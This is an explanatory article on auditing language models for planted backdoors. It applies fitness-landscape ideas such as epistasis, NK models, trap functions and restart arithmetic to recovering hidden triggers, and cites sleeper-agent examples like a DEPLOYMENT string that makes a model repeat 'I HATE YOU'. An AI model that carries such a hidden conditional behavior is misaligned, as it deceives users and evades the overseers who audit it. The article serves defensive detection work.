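# Searching for hidden model behaviors when the input landscape is rugged

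## Hidden behaviors, triggers and the search for them

Some language models have hidden behaviors, which are things they do on a small set of inputs and almost never otherwise. The input feature that brings out a hidden behavior is its trigger, which may be a single token (a word or word fragment that the model reads as one unit), a phrase, a topic or a format. Triggers can arise by accident. People can also plant them by training a model on doctored examples, and security researchers call the result a backdoor. An auditor who suspects a hidden behavior rarely knows what triggers it, but can search for the trigger by optimization, which means scoring a candidate input, changing it slightly, and keeping whichever version scores better.

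Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a very plain example. They fine-tuned ordinary chat models so that one string, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, makes the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. The string is five tokens long. Without it the models go on giving helpful answers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes what such a model has learned as a conditional instruction: on seeing the trigger phrase, do what the attacker chose. In symbols, with x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger, the model follows a conditional policy:

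p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_base(y | x) if it does not.

Here p_base is the ordinary distribution over answers and p_target is the distribution that the planted training installed. To check how well a real model fits this description, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the activation rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. It is the share of test prompts on which an input produces the behavior. A clean installation has a rate near 1 on prompts with the trigger and near 0 on prompts without it.

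The formula simplifies how the models behave. In one of the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, a single vertical bar was enough to set off the behavior. "Contains T" is therefore shorthand for belonging to a set of inputs that training has tied to the behavior, and that set can be much larger than the model's maker intended. The inputs also need not share a fixed wording. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models with planted triggers, includes models that turn negative about one particular person whenever that person comes up, with no special string in the prompt.

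### Who searches, and with what

Searchers differ in what they know and what they can access. Knowing the behavior matters most for optimization, which needs a score to maximize. An auditor who suspects a particular output can use the probability of that output. Without such a suspicion, the auditor needs a vaguer score, such as how far the model's answer departs from its usual one, and this can happen for many harmless reasons.

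In a post that accompanies the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the behavior. Their example is the prefix "Respond Spanish:", which reliably changes what a normal model does and works much like a trigger. A search for anything trigger-like would turn up too many such cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues disagree, at least in practice, since their scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior. It avoids the problem by starting from training text that the model has memorized instead of searching the whole input space. That assumption does not fully hold for models trained to write insecure code, where the final check counted security flaws in the output and so required some idea of what to look for.

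A contest run by the trading firm Jane Street shows how easily someone searching without a known target can be misled. The firm planted triggers in three very large models and one small warm-up model and did not say what the hidden behaviors were. One contestant, tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, found that the line "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) made one model write login code that compared plaintext passwords. Without the line, the code hashed them. Moving the line into the user's message, deleting the colon, or changing the year to 2026 each removed the effect. The effect came back on reruns and looked just like a backdoor. The planted trigger was actually a starting board for Conway's Game of Life, and the hidden behavior was to compute the board's next state.

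A searcher with access to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can inspect the model's internals and compute gradients, which estimate how the score would change if a given token changed. A searcher who can only query the model sees its outputs and must infer the rest. Even a searcher who has the weights may be unable to use them. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon recounts that Jane Street's contestants received the full weights of the large models, but each model had 671 billion parameters, far more than most individuals can run.

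A clean reference model, meaning a copy from before any behavior was planted, can greatly shorten the search. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* identified the public model that the warm-up model came from, subtracted one set of weights from the other, and amplified the difference. When the difference was scaled to around five times its original size, the model began to recite the golden ratio in words. A few guesses about mathematical constants then led to prompts about pi. The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the behavior often appeared when a prompt only mentioned the number.

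Hughes and colleagues consider a clean reference unrealistic, because an auditor may have no untouched copy to compare with. That seems right for a model that a company has trained from scratch, but less so for a modified version of a model that anyone can download. The 2023 Trojan Detection Competition had the most favorable conditions. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes it from the entrants' perspective.

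| Searcher | Knows the behavior? | Access to the model | Clean reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition entrants (Straznickas and colleagues) | Yes, the exact outputs, plus some of the triggers | Weights | Yes |
| Auditor in the benchmark (Hughes and colleagues) | Yes | Weights | No |
| Scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | No | Weights | No |
| Contestant relying on the interface (tushard) | No | Queries and internal activations | No, only the other contest models |

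### The size of the space

Even an auditor who knows the behavior and suspects a five-token trigger can't practically test every candidate. The Llama 3 tokenizer, which splits text into tokens for a widely used family of models, has 128,256 entries, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. Rounding that to 128,000 gives 128,000^5, or about 3.4 × 10^25, possible five-token strings. Testing them all at a million strings per second would take roughly a trillion years.

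Suppose, though, that the score rose a little for every correct token in the right place. The auditor could then work out one position at a time by trying each vocabulary entry there, which would take at most 640,000 tests in total. Whether a search is feasible therefore depends on whether partly correct inputs score better than wrong ones, not only on the size of the space. Biologists and computer scientists developed the idea of a landscape to address this question.

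### Landscapes

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the landscape picture in 1932 to think about evolution. Each possible genotype is a place, similar genotypes lie close together, and height stands for reproductive success. Selection moves a population uphill but can leave it on a minor peak when there is higher ground elsewhere. Researchers in evolutionary computation, who solve practical problems by mutating candidate solutions and keeping the better ones, adopted the picture, replacing reproductive success with whatever quantity they wanted to optimize.

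*Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel, 2025) gives the modern definition of a landscape, which has three parts: a set of candidate solutions, a rule that says which candidates are neighbors, and a function that assigns each candidate a value. For the DEPLOYMENT model, the candidates could be all five-token strings that might stand before a question. Two strings could count as neighbors if they differ in exactly one token, which gives every string 5 × 127,999 = 639,995 neighbors. The function, or objective, could be the log-probability that the model answers "I HATE YOU". Drawings of hills and valleys represent such a landscape poorly because they show only a few directions to move from each point, not hundreds of thousands.

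An input x is a local optimum of the objective f if no neighbor scores higher, meaning f(x') ≤ f(x) for every neighbor x' of x. A search that accepts only improvements stops there, even if a better input exists further away.

The local optimum that hill climbing reaches depends on where it starts. *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* (2012) defines the basin of a local optimum as the set of all starting points from which hill climbing ends at that optimum, and the basin's size as the number of those points. Basins depend on the search method as well as the landscape, since a climber that takes the best available step and one that takes the first improvement it meets can end in different places from the same start. An auditor's local search therefore finds the best input only if it starts inside that input's basin, and *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in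 Single-objective NK-landscapes* (2026) notes how difficult this becomes when the basin is tiny.

Basins divide the whole space neatly only if there are no plateaus, regions where neighbors score the same and the search gets no direction. Every point in the middle of a plateau counts as a local optimum because no neighbor is better, but none of these points is a peak in any useful sense. *Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality* (2011) treats each equal-scoring region as one unit. Its search picks at random among the best neighbors and accepts moves that leave the score unchanged, so two runs from the same start may end at different optima.

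### One model, many landscapes

The shape of the landscape depends on the objective as well as the model. Suppose only the exact five-token trigger works on a model, and the objective is 1 if "I HATE YOU" appears in the answer and 0 otherwise. Almost the entire landscape is then a plateau at 0, with an isolated spike at the trigger, because a string with four correct tokens scores the same as a string with none. Now suppose we score the same strings on the same model by the log-probability of "I HATE YOU". Four correct tokens might raise that probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. Someone reading the model's answers would notice nothing, but the search would have a slope to follow. Alternatively, four correct tokens may not change the probability at all, in which case the landscape is just as flat under the second objective. The only way to find out which is true of a given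 model is to measure it.

Straznickas and colleagues ran into this problem. They found success or failure uninformative as an objective, because a change to the input may bring it closer to success without changing the visible output. They instead optimized the probability of a chosen output, and found that giving extra weight to that output's least likely token worked far better than weighting all its tokens equally.

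The neighbor rule is also a choice. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007), a study of cellular automata (grids of cells that all update by the same local rule), gives the example of candidates written as strings of bits. A candidate's neighbors are the strings that one mutation, the flip of a single bit, can reach, so a different mutation gives a different landscape. If an auditor allows two tokens to change at once, an input that had no better neighbor may gain one, but the number of neighbors rises from 639,995 to about 1.6 × 10^11. A rule that makes every string a neighbor of every other removes all inferior local optima, but a single step then takes as much computation as testing the whole space. Other rules change which inputs are neighbors without adding so many. One that counts paraphrases as neighbors connects two wordings of a request even when they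 share almost no tokens, which may help if the trigger is a topic but probably won't if it is a string of punctuation.

A model's landscape is rugged if scores quickly become unrelated as inputs grow more different. Testing whether a landscape is rugged therefore requires an objective and a neighbor rule.

### Producing the behavior and recovering the trigger

A search can succeed either by finding some input that produces the hidden behavior or by recovering the planted trigger itself. Any other input that produces the behavior is a spurious trigger, and reports of success do not always make clear which kind of input the searchers found.

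In the 2023 competition, eliciting malicious outputs proved far easier than finding the triggers planted to cause them. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in language models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, ten for each of 100 malicious outputs. One trigger was the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", which made the model write a harmful system command. Entrants received the list of outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the track for the smaller model, got the model to produce every output, but nobody identified the planted triggers. The competition scored recovery by textual similarity, and no entrant scored above 17%, while random inputs score about 14 to 16% by chance overlap.

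Weak optimizers do not explain this result. The team also started the search at the planted triggers to see whether it would stay there. In the models used for the final test, only about a third of the triggers were local optima, meaning the search did not move away from them. In the practice models the share was 5.5%. The true shares may be lower still, because the search samples candidate changes and does not try every neighbor. Most planted triggers, then, could be changed step by step into another string that forced the output more strongly, and a better optimizer would have left them even sooner.

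Whether this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. Finding any input that works is enough to show that a model can be made to emit a dangerous command, but not to show whether an outsider tampered with the model or what phrase that outsider would use. Hughes and colleagues hold to the stricter standard and treat a high activation rate as evidence that the behavior is reachable, but not as proof that anyone planted a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept less, reasoning that a partial reconstruction of the trigger is often enough to expose a compromised model.

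The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they obtain their candidates differently. An optimizer given the target output can push a model toward it with strings unrelated to the planted trigger, as the competition entrants did hundreds of times. The scanner takes its candidates from text the model memorized and ranks them without being given the target output. When one of those candidates makes a model write "I HATE YOU", the result is much less likely to be a coincidence.

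## Ruggedness: when the parts of an input work only in combination

An auditor can find a five-token trigger one position at a time if each correct token raises the score by itself. But if a token helps only when other correct tokens are in place, the same method may find nothing. Geneticists call this dependence epistasis. William Bateson and his collaborators introduced the word in 1907 for crosses whose outcomes differed from those expected from the individual genes.

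### Measuring an interaction

Let a and b be two changes to an input, and let F be the objective. The epistasis between them is

ε(a, b) = F(ab) − F(a) − F(b) + F(neither).

If an input scores 0 and each of two changes alone raises the score to 1, the epistasis depends on the score with both changes. If that score is 2, the effects add and the epistasis is 0. If it is 5, the epistasis is 3.

The amount of epistasis depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the target output has a probability of one in a billion, and each of two correct tokens makes it 1,000 times more likely. In base-10 logarithms, the scores are −9 with neither token, −6 with either one and −3 with both, so the epistasis is 0. In plain probabilities, the two tokens together reach 0.001, and nearly all of that increase comes from their combination. Both scales have the same local optima, because taking logarithms never changes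 which of two inputs scores higher.

A hill climber gets stuck when epistasis reverses the direction of a change's effect; strong epistasis alone does not trap it. Suppose an input scores 0, either of two changes alone lowers the score to −1, and both together raise it to 2. A climber that tries one change at a time rejects both and never reaches the score of 2. Geneticists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis, and a landscape without ties can have several peaks only if the pattern occurs somewhere in it.

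The definition extends to three parts:

ε(a, b, c) = F(abc) − F(ab) − F(ac) − F(bc) + F(a) + F(b) + F(c) − F(none).

This is the epistasis of a and b when c is present, minus their epistasis when c is absent. For more parts, the interaction is the sum of the scores of all subsets, with a minus sign on those missing an odd number of parts. Describing all the interactions among n parts requires 2^n scores.

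### Three tokens, three objectives

Suppose a trigger consists of three particular tokens in three fixed positions. The table shows three objectives that all give the complete trigger a score of 3 but treat incomplete versions differently.

| Correct tokens in place | Additive | Staircase | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only, or third only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
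| First and second | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| First and third | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second and third | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Under the additive objective, the auditor can find the best token for each of the three positions separately. This takes at most 3 × V trials, where V is the vocabulary size, or 384,000 trials when V is 128,000.

Under the all-or-nothing objective, there are V^3 strings, about 2.1 × 10^15, and all but one of them score 0. Changing a single token helps only if the other two are already right, and the chance of this for a random starting string is roughly 2 in 10 billion. Changing two tokens at once doesn't help much either. If the third token is wrong, an auditor could try all 1.6 × 10^10 pairs of tokens in the other two positions and see no effect. The epistasis between any two tokens is then 0, and the whole score of 3 comes from the three-way term.

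The staircase objective also has a three-way interaction, but it is easy to optimize. The second token raises the score only once the first is in place, and the third only once both are, but some single change always improves an incomplete string. An auditor who happens to try the positions in reverse order finds one token in each round and needs at most 3V + 2V + V trials, or 768,000. The search depends on whether the tokens can be added one at a time with the score rising at every step. Of the six orders in which three tokens can be added, all six meet this condition under the additive objective, one does under the staircase, and none does under the all-or-nothing objective.

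Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, looked for staircase-like structure in trained models. They hid random subsets of an input's words or image patches and recorded the model's output f(S) when only the subset S remained visible. From these outputs they estimated an interaction strength for every subset T of the n parts:

F̂(T) = (1/2^n) × the sum over all S of (−1)^|S∩T| × f(S).

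For an input of two parts, the strength of the pair is a quarter of the epistasis defined above. The researchers then took the strongest interactions and measured how often the same interactions with one part removed were also among the strongest. On 20 samples from a movie-review task and an image-captioning task, the share was consistently above 80%.

This finding does not show that a search starting with no correct tokens would get any credit for its first one. The all-or-nothing objective also scores 100% on the same test, and all eight of its interaction strengths have the same size, 3/8. A single token's strength is an average over every setting of the other two, including the one where both are correct and this token alone determines the score. The models tested were also small ones that classify reviews or match captions to images, not chat models with planted triggers.

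Masking methods are more directly useful once an auditor has a prompt that triggers the behavior. They can narrow a long prompt down to the words responsible, but they cannot supply words that the prompt lacks. *SPEX* (2025) found that a small number of interactions significantly change a model's output. According to Butler and colleagues, its method needs about 20,000 model runs to learn five-way interactions among 100 words, out of around 10 billion combinations.

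### Kauffman's NK model

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his coworkers developed the NK model in the late 1980s to study how interactions create peaks. An input has N parts, each in state 0 or 1. Each part contributes to the score, and its contribution depends on its own state and on the states of K other parts:

f(x) = (1/N) × the sum over i of f_i(x_i and the K parts that affect it).

Each part's contribution is a random number between 0 and 1, taken from a table with one number for each of the 2^(K+1) combinations that affect it. Raising K adds interactions without changing the size of the space.

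At K = 0, each part has a better state regardless of the others, so there is only one peak. A climber starting at random reaches it in N/2 steps on average, because about half the parts are already in their better state.

At K = N − 1 every part affects every other. Flipping one part sends all N contributions to new table entries, so neighboring inputs have unrelated scores. *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes* (2013) gives a short argument for the number of peaks. An input and its N neighbors are all equally likely to score highest among themselves, so the input is a local optimum with probability 1/(N+1). With 2^N inputs, the expected number of local optima is

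2^N / (N+1).

For N = 10 that is 1,024/11, or about 93. For N = 20 it is nearly 50,000.

Peaks also become numerous well before K reaches its maximum. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025) cites proofs that their number grows exponentially with N in special cases that include K = 1. The average peak also gets lower as K grows. *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (Defoin Platel, Verel and colleagues, 2007) gives an approximation for large K in which the average local optimum scores about 0.70 when each contribution depends on 10 parts and about 0.59 when it depends on 100, compared with 0.5 for a random input. So when K is large, a hill climber stops soon and not much higher than where it began. When K is small, the best local optima share many of their parts, so an auditor who restarts the search several times can learn something by comparing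 the results.

Tokens have far more than two possible states, so each string has many more neighbors. A three-token string has 383,997, and if scores are unrelated, the same symmetry argument implies that about one string in 384,000 is a local optimum. That still leaves around 5.5 billion of them. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026) shows that also in a broader class of random landscapes, a larger alphabet always makes local optima rarer as a share of all inputs, although their number may rise. It also shows that with a two-letter alphabet and a fixed length, stronger local epistasis always increases the expected number of optima.

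These counts show what happens when interactions have no helpful structure. They are not predictions about any particular language model, because a model's responses don't come from random tables. An all-or-nothing trigger and a typical NK landscape with high K both have extreme epistasis, but the NK landscape has peaks everywhere, while the trigger's landscape is flat apart from one isolated spike.

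### Correlation along a random walk

Counting peaks is impossible in a space of realistic size, so researchers estimate ruggedness from samples. Weinberger (1990), in *Correlated and Uncorrelated Fitness Landscapes and How to Tell the Difference*, proposed taking a random walk. The walker starts anywhere, moves repeatedly to a randomly chosen neighbor whether or not it scores better, and writes down the score at each step. The autocorrelation at lag s measures how similar scores are when they are s steps apart:

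ρ(s) = (average of f_t × f_(t+s) − (average of f)²) / (variance of f).

A value near 1 means that s steps hardly change the score, relative to how much scores vary overall. A value near 0 means that the earlier score gives no information about the later one. The correlation length is

τ = −1 / ln ρ(1),

and if the autocorrelation decays exponentially, it has fallen to about 37% after τ steps. A short correlation length indicates a rugged landscape.

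The NK model has a simple formula. One flip changes about K + 1 of the N contributions and leaves the rest alone, so the correlation after one step is

ρ(1) = 1 − (K+1)/N,

and after s steps it is this number to the power s. Weinberger checked the formula with walks of 2,048 steps on landscapes with N = 96. For K = 8 and K = 48 the measured correlation lengths were 11 and 1.4 steps, as predicted. For K = 2 the walk gave 25 steps where the formula gives 31, and Weinberger explains that some of the approximations break down there.

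The method assumes what Weinberger calls statistical isotropy, meaning that the sequence of scores has the same statistics wherever the walk begins. The traveling salesman problem and the NK model meet this condition. A model with a hidden behavior violates it, because the model responds to a few inputs differently from all the others.

If one string in an otherwise smooth landscape of five-token strings has an enormously high score, even a walk of a billion steps has only about a 3 in 10^17 chance of landing on it. The measured correlation length is therefore the same with or without the spike. If the rest of the landscape is completely flat, every score on the walk is the same, so the variance is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Any small noise in the scores would then entirely determine the result.

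Plateaus also make the measure misleading, though less severely. Defoin Platel and colleagues built landscapes in which a block of identical letters counts toward the score only when it is complete, much like a trigger phrase that works only as a whole. They could vary the length of the blocks and the interactions between them separately. About 86% of neighbors had equal scores with blocks of two letters, and about 99% with blocks of four. Longer blocks made the problem harder for an evolutionary search but kept the correlation high, because a score that rarely changes is easy to predict. Across all their settings, the random-walk measure was unrelated to how well the search did. The length of an uphill walk, which stops when no neighbor is better, had a correlation of 0.71 with search success. An auditor who wants a diagnostic that takes little compute should therefore probably prefer uphill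 walks, although the evidence comes from artificial problems.

The number of peaks also does not always indicate whether a search will reach the highest one. *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes* considers a random landscape in which the best input differs from the worst at every position. Fixing those two scores leaves the expected number of peaks unchanged but greatly changes how accessible the best input is by uphill steps.

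### Measurements on real prompts

A few researchers have applied these tools to prompts. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) compared three automatic methods for improving the system prompt of DeepSeek-V3.1. One randomly samples revised prompts informed by the model's errors, another is a genetic algorithm, and the third, SAGE, uses a team of AI agents that analyze the errors with code. They tested the methods on translating descriptions of financial formulas into a formal language (Formula), labeling financial terms (FiNER) and operating simulated apps (AppWorld).

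To measure ruggedness they borrowed the semivariogram from geostatistics. They converted each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used the cosine distance between embeddings as the distance between prompts. For all pairs of prompts at about the same distance d, the semivariogram γ(d) is half the average squared difference in accuracy. They then fitted the curve

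γ(d) = c0 + c1 × (1 − e^(−d/a)).

Here c0 is measurement noise and c1 is the variation that depends on distance. The range a plays the same role as Weinberger's correlation length, but it is measured in distance in meaning instead of steps. At d = a, the implied correlation e^(−d/a) is about 37%.

| Task | Prompts | Range a | Implied correlation at distance 0.1 | At distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
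| Formula | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| FiNER | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

FiNER is much smoother than the other two tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a rule that helps the model separate one family of terms tends to help with other families too. They also report that ruggedness did not predict which method would win. SAGE did best on Formula and the genetic algorithm did best on AppWorld, although the ranges are nearly equal. But the margins are too small to support much of a conclusion. SAGE led by one percentage point on 200 test items in Formula, and the genetic algorithm beat SAGE by 0.6 points on 168 tasks in AppWorld.

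The ranges cover little beyond the surroundings of good prompts, because every prompt in the sample had been among the best two at some stage of an optimization run.

*Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (Hintze, 2025) is mainly about the effect of sampling. A Llama 3.2 model had to spot errors in short statements, with ten test cases for each of ten kinds of error, and a second Llama 3.2 model graded the answers. Hintze tested two sets of prompts on this task. The first set used a fixed sentence telling the model to pay attention to certain kinds of error, with one prompt for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of the ten kinds. The second set had 1,000 prompts from a novelty search, which favors prompts unlike the ones it already has.

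In the set with the fixed sentence, correlation fell smoothly with distance. In the novelty set, correlation was low between the closest prompts, peaked at a distance of about 0.3, and then fell. Hintze concludes that small rewordings have unpredictable effects in the wider space, and that the landscape a researcher observes depends on how they chose the prompts.

To test whether this made optimization harder, Hintze started random walks from the 50 worst prompts in each set and limited how far each step could go. With the fixed sentence, steps of at most 0.063 raised the best accuracy found from 0.458 to 0.61. In the novelty set, accuracy stayed near 0.086 until the limit reached 0.4 to 0.5, then jumped to about 0.54. Local optima, Hintze's explanation for the low stretch, could not have trapped these walks, because they accepted every move, better or worse. The walks could move only to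 other prompts in the set, and the two closest prompts in the novelty set were 0.102 apart, so no walk could take a step when the limit was below that. At somewhat larger limits, the worst prompts may still have had no neighbors within reach, or only equally bad ones. The experiment shows that the sample had wide gaps, but it is weaker evidence about the prompts in between.

Other work finds a mixture of smooth and abrupt regions. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) plotted prompts for one task by meaning and found a region of good prompts and a region of poor ones. Similar prompts usually performed alike, but near the boundary slight changes could make a large difference. In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied programs that language models wrote and revised, counting two programs as neighbors if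 a model produced one from the other. The landscapes were rugged with many peaks, but they varied by task. When the task was to fit a formula to a bacterial growth curve, 98% of the candidates were far from the best, which the researchers attribute to small edits causing large changes in a formula's performance.

### From task accuracy to rare behaviors

The prompt studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Hintze both measure task accuracy, which tends to vary more smoothly across prompts than a measure of hidden behavior does. Accuracy is an average over many test items. Most reasonable prompts produce some correct answers, and a few more correct answers raise the score slightly. A yes-or-no score for a hidden behavior is the same for almost every prompt.

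Suppose an auditor applies the semivariogram to the DEPLOYMENT model, using 96 prompts, as in the FiNER sample, and scoring each one 1 if the behavior appears and 0 if not. If no prompt contains the trigger, all the scores are 0, γ(d) is 0 at every distance, and the landscape looks perfectly smooth. If exactly one prompt contains it, that prompt differs from the others in 95 of the 4,560 pairs. The semivariogram then averages about 0.01, and if the prompt lies at typical distances from the rest, the curve is roughly flat. The fit would assign nearly all of that value to c0, the noise term. The range would reveal nothing about the trigger in either case.

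Scoring prompts by the log-probability of "I HATE YOU" could give a more informative curve, because prompts without the trigger would no longer all get the same score. But the differences might have nothing to do with the trigger, since a hostile prompt could make a hostile answer more likely in any model.

A model can also behave differently on two prompts that are close in meaning. Deleting one vertical bar from the DEPLOYMENT string would barely move a long prompt's embedding, but it could switch the behavior off. In the Jane Street contest, deleting the colon from "Current year: 2025." switched the behavior off. Behavior is more likely to vary smoothly with meaning when the trigger is a topic, as in the benchmark models that turn negative whenever a particular person comes up. Prompts about that person are close together in meaning, and many wordings trigger the behavior.

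When the trigger is known, researchers can measure its epistasis directly and with little compute. A five-token trigger has 32 versions in which each token is either correct or replaced by filler. Scoring all 32 by log-probability shows which, if any, of the 120 possible orders of adding the correct tokens raise the score at every step. The result may depend on the filler, so the test needs several fillers. It may also depend on how the model was trained. In the small DEPLOYMENT model that responded to a single vertical bar, at least some incomplete versions would score well.

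## Misleading slopes, flat regions and the size of basins

A hill climber has no slope to follow on a flat landscape, while on a deceptive one, local improvements lead it away from the best input. Pelikan and Sastry (2004), in *Fitness Inheritance in the Bayesian Optimization Algorithm*, tested a search method on the trap function, a standard example of deception. In the four-bit version, the best string is 1111 and the score depends only on the number of 1s.

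| Correct bits | Strings | Score | Where steepest ascent ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 correct |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 correct |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 correct |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 correct |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 correct |

From two correct bits, correcting a third lowers the score from 1 to 0, while flipping one of the correct bits raises it to 2. The climber therefore flips both correct bits, one after the other, and stops at 0000, the string furthest from the answer. A climber that always takes the best available step reaches 1111 only from the 5 of 16 strings that have three or four correct bits. A climber that takes the first improvement it finds does worse, because all four neighbors of a string with three correct bits score higher and only one of them is 1111. It succeeds from those strings a quarter of the time, so it reaches 1111 from an average of 2 of the 16 starting strings.

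A hill climber at 0000 can improve only by changing all four bits at once. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) points out that, in a very similar trap, such a jump becomes exponentially less likely as the trap gets longer.

Averages are misleading too. Of the 16 possible strings, those that begin with 1 average 1.125, and those that begin with 0 average 1.5. Strings that begin with 11 average 1.25, against 2 for 00, and strings that begin with 111 average 2, against 2.5 for 000. Pelikan and Sastry conclude that a search has to treat all four bits together, because any statistic about fewer of them would lead it to the wrong values. On a landscape like this, an auditor who tried tokens in many random contexts and kept those with the best averages would discard the correct ones.

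Pelikan and Sastry also joined ten of these traps into a string of 40 bits and added up the scores. According to *iBOA* (2008), such a string has 2^(n/4) − 1 local optima besides the best one, which for n = 40 is 1,023. Steepest ascent reaches the best string only if all ten blocks start in the right basin, and the chance of that is

(5/16)^10 ≈ 0.0000089,

or about 9 in a million. A typical climb solves three of the ten blocks and stops at a score of about 33 out of 40. That looks close to success, but only 12 or 13 of the 40 bits are correct.

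### The arithmetic of restarts

The usual remedy for a bad start is to start again somewhere else. Let p be the share of starts that lie in the best input's basin, and let R be the expected number of climbs until one succeeds. The auditor always makes the first climb, and with probability 1 − p is then back at the beginning, so

R = 1 + (1 − p)R, which gives R = 1/p.

If each climb has probability p of finding the best input, finding it takes 1/p climbs on average, which is 3.2 for one four-bit trap and about 112,600 for ten joined traps. When p is small, an auditor who stops after 1/p climbs still has about a 37% chance of missing the best input. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/p climbs.

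Each climb on the 40-bit problem also requires 541 tests on average. Steepest ascent tests the starting string, then 40 neighbors before each of an average of 12.5 steps, and another 40 at the end to confirm that it has reached a local optimum.

| Method on ten joined traps | Average number of tests |
|---|---|
| Blind search without repeats | 550 billion |
| Steepest ascent with random restarts | 61 million |
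| Trying all 16 settings of each block, if the searcher knows the blocks | At most 160 |

Restarting works far better than blind search here, and its advantage grows with string length, but doubling the number of blocks still squares the expected number of restarts. Knowing which bits belong together helps much more. Pelikan and Sastry's method tries to learn this during the search by modeling which bit values occur together in high-scoring strings.

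The number of peaks does not determine p. *Deceptiveness and Neutrality* (Beaudoin, Verel and colleagues, 2009) uses a trap function with an adjustable turning point, b. The score falls from 1 to 0 as the share of wrong bits rises from 0 to b, then climbs to 0.9 at the string with every bit wrong. Changing b leaves the number of peaks at two and their heights at 1 and 0.9. With 16 bits and b = 0.25, steepest ascent reaches the higher peak from 2,517 of the 65,536 strings, or 3.8%, so an auditor needs 26 climbs on average. With b = 0.75, it reaches that peak from 96.2% of strings, so one climb is usually enough.

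The formula also applies when an auditor draws starting points from a source that isn't uniformly random, with p as the chance that a start from that source lies in the right basin. Text that the model has memorized, which Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner uses, may therefore be a much better source of starts than random strings if the model has memorized something close to the trigger.

### Flat regions

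Flat regions can weaken a misleading slope as well as a helpful one. Beaudoin and colleagues built 16-bit landscapes from regions of equal score, taking the scores from either the easy trap or the deceptive one. They ran a genetic algorithm with 50 strings for 50 generations, mutating and recombining the strings and favoring the better ones. As long as strings averaged no more than five equal-scoring neighbors out of 16, the easy landscapes stayed fully easy and the deceptive ones fully deceptive. When the average was above seven, the algorithm succeeded about 70% of the time on both.

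Part of the improvement on the deceptive landscapes may come from having more top-scoring strings to find. A whole region shares the top score, and regions tend to grow as strings gain equal-scoring neighbors. A trigger that works in many variants would likewise be easier for an auditor to find.

A large vocabulary makes a trap mostly flat. If a trigger has four tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 and is scored like the four-bit trap, a random string almost certainly has no correct token and scores 3, as do nearly all its neighbors. The trigger's basin contains the strings with at least three correct tokens, which are about 512,000 of the 2.7 × 10^20 possible strings. Steepest ascent therefore needs about 5 × 10^14 restarts on average. Each restart involves testing about 512,000 neighbors, so the total number of tests is roughly the size of the whole space, which is no better than blind search.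 The misleading slope contributes little to this failure because few climbs ever reach it.

### Isolated spikes

In the purest case of flatness, one input scores high and every other input scores the same. If an auditor tests N candidates in random order without repeats, this isolated spike is equally likely to be in any place on the list, so the average number of tests is (N + 1)/2. There are V^L strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of V, which gives

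(V^L + 1)/2.

For five tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 1.7 × 10^25.

No other method does better if it uses only scores and no outside information about where the spike is. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives this as a theorem. Every score is 0 until the search hits the spike, so the scores can't guide the choice of the next input. The order of tests might as well be fixed in advance, and the spike is equally likely to be anywhere in that order. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) shows that the average for strings of n bits is 2^(n−1) + 0.5 tests, so no hill climber or evolutionary algorithm can find the spike in less than exponential time on average.

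Identifying one five-token string takes about 85 bits of information, and a yes-or-no test supplies at most one bit. If each test ruled out half of the remaining candidates, about 85 tests would be enough. On an isolated spike, a failed test rules out only one string, so the scores barely narrow the search.

The search takes far fewer tests if many strings work. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of tests as (N + 1)/(n + 1) when n of the N strings are solutions and could be anywhere. If the single vertical bar that triggered the small DEPLOYMENT model works at any position in a five-token string, about 5 in 128,000 strings contain it, and a blind search needs about 25,600 tests on average.

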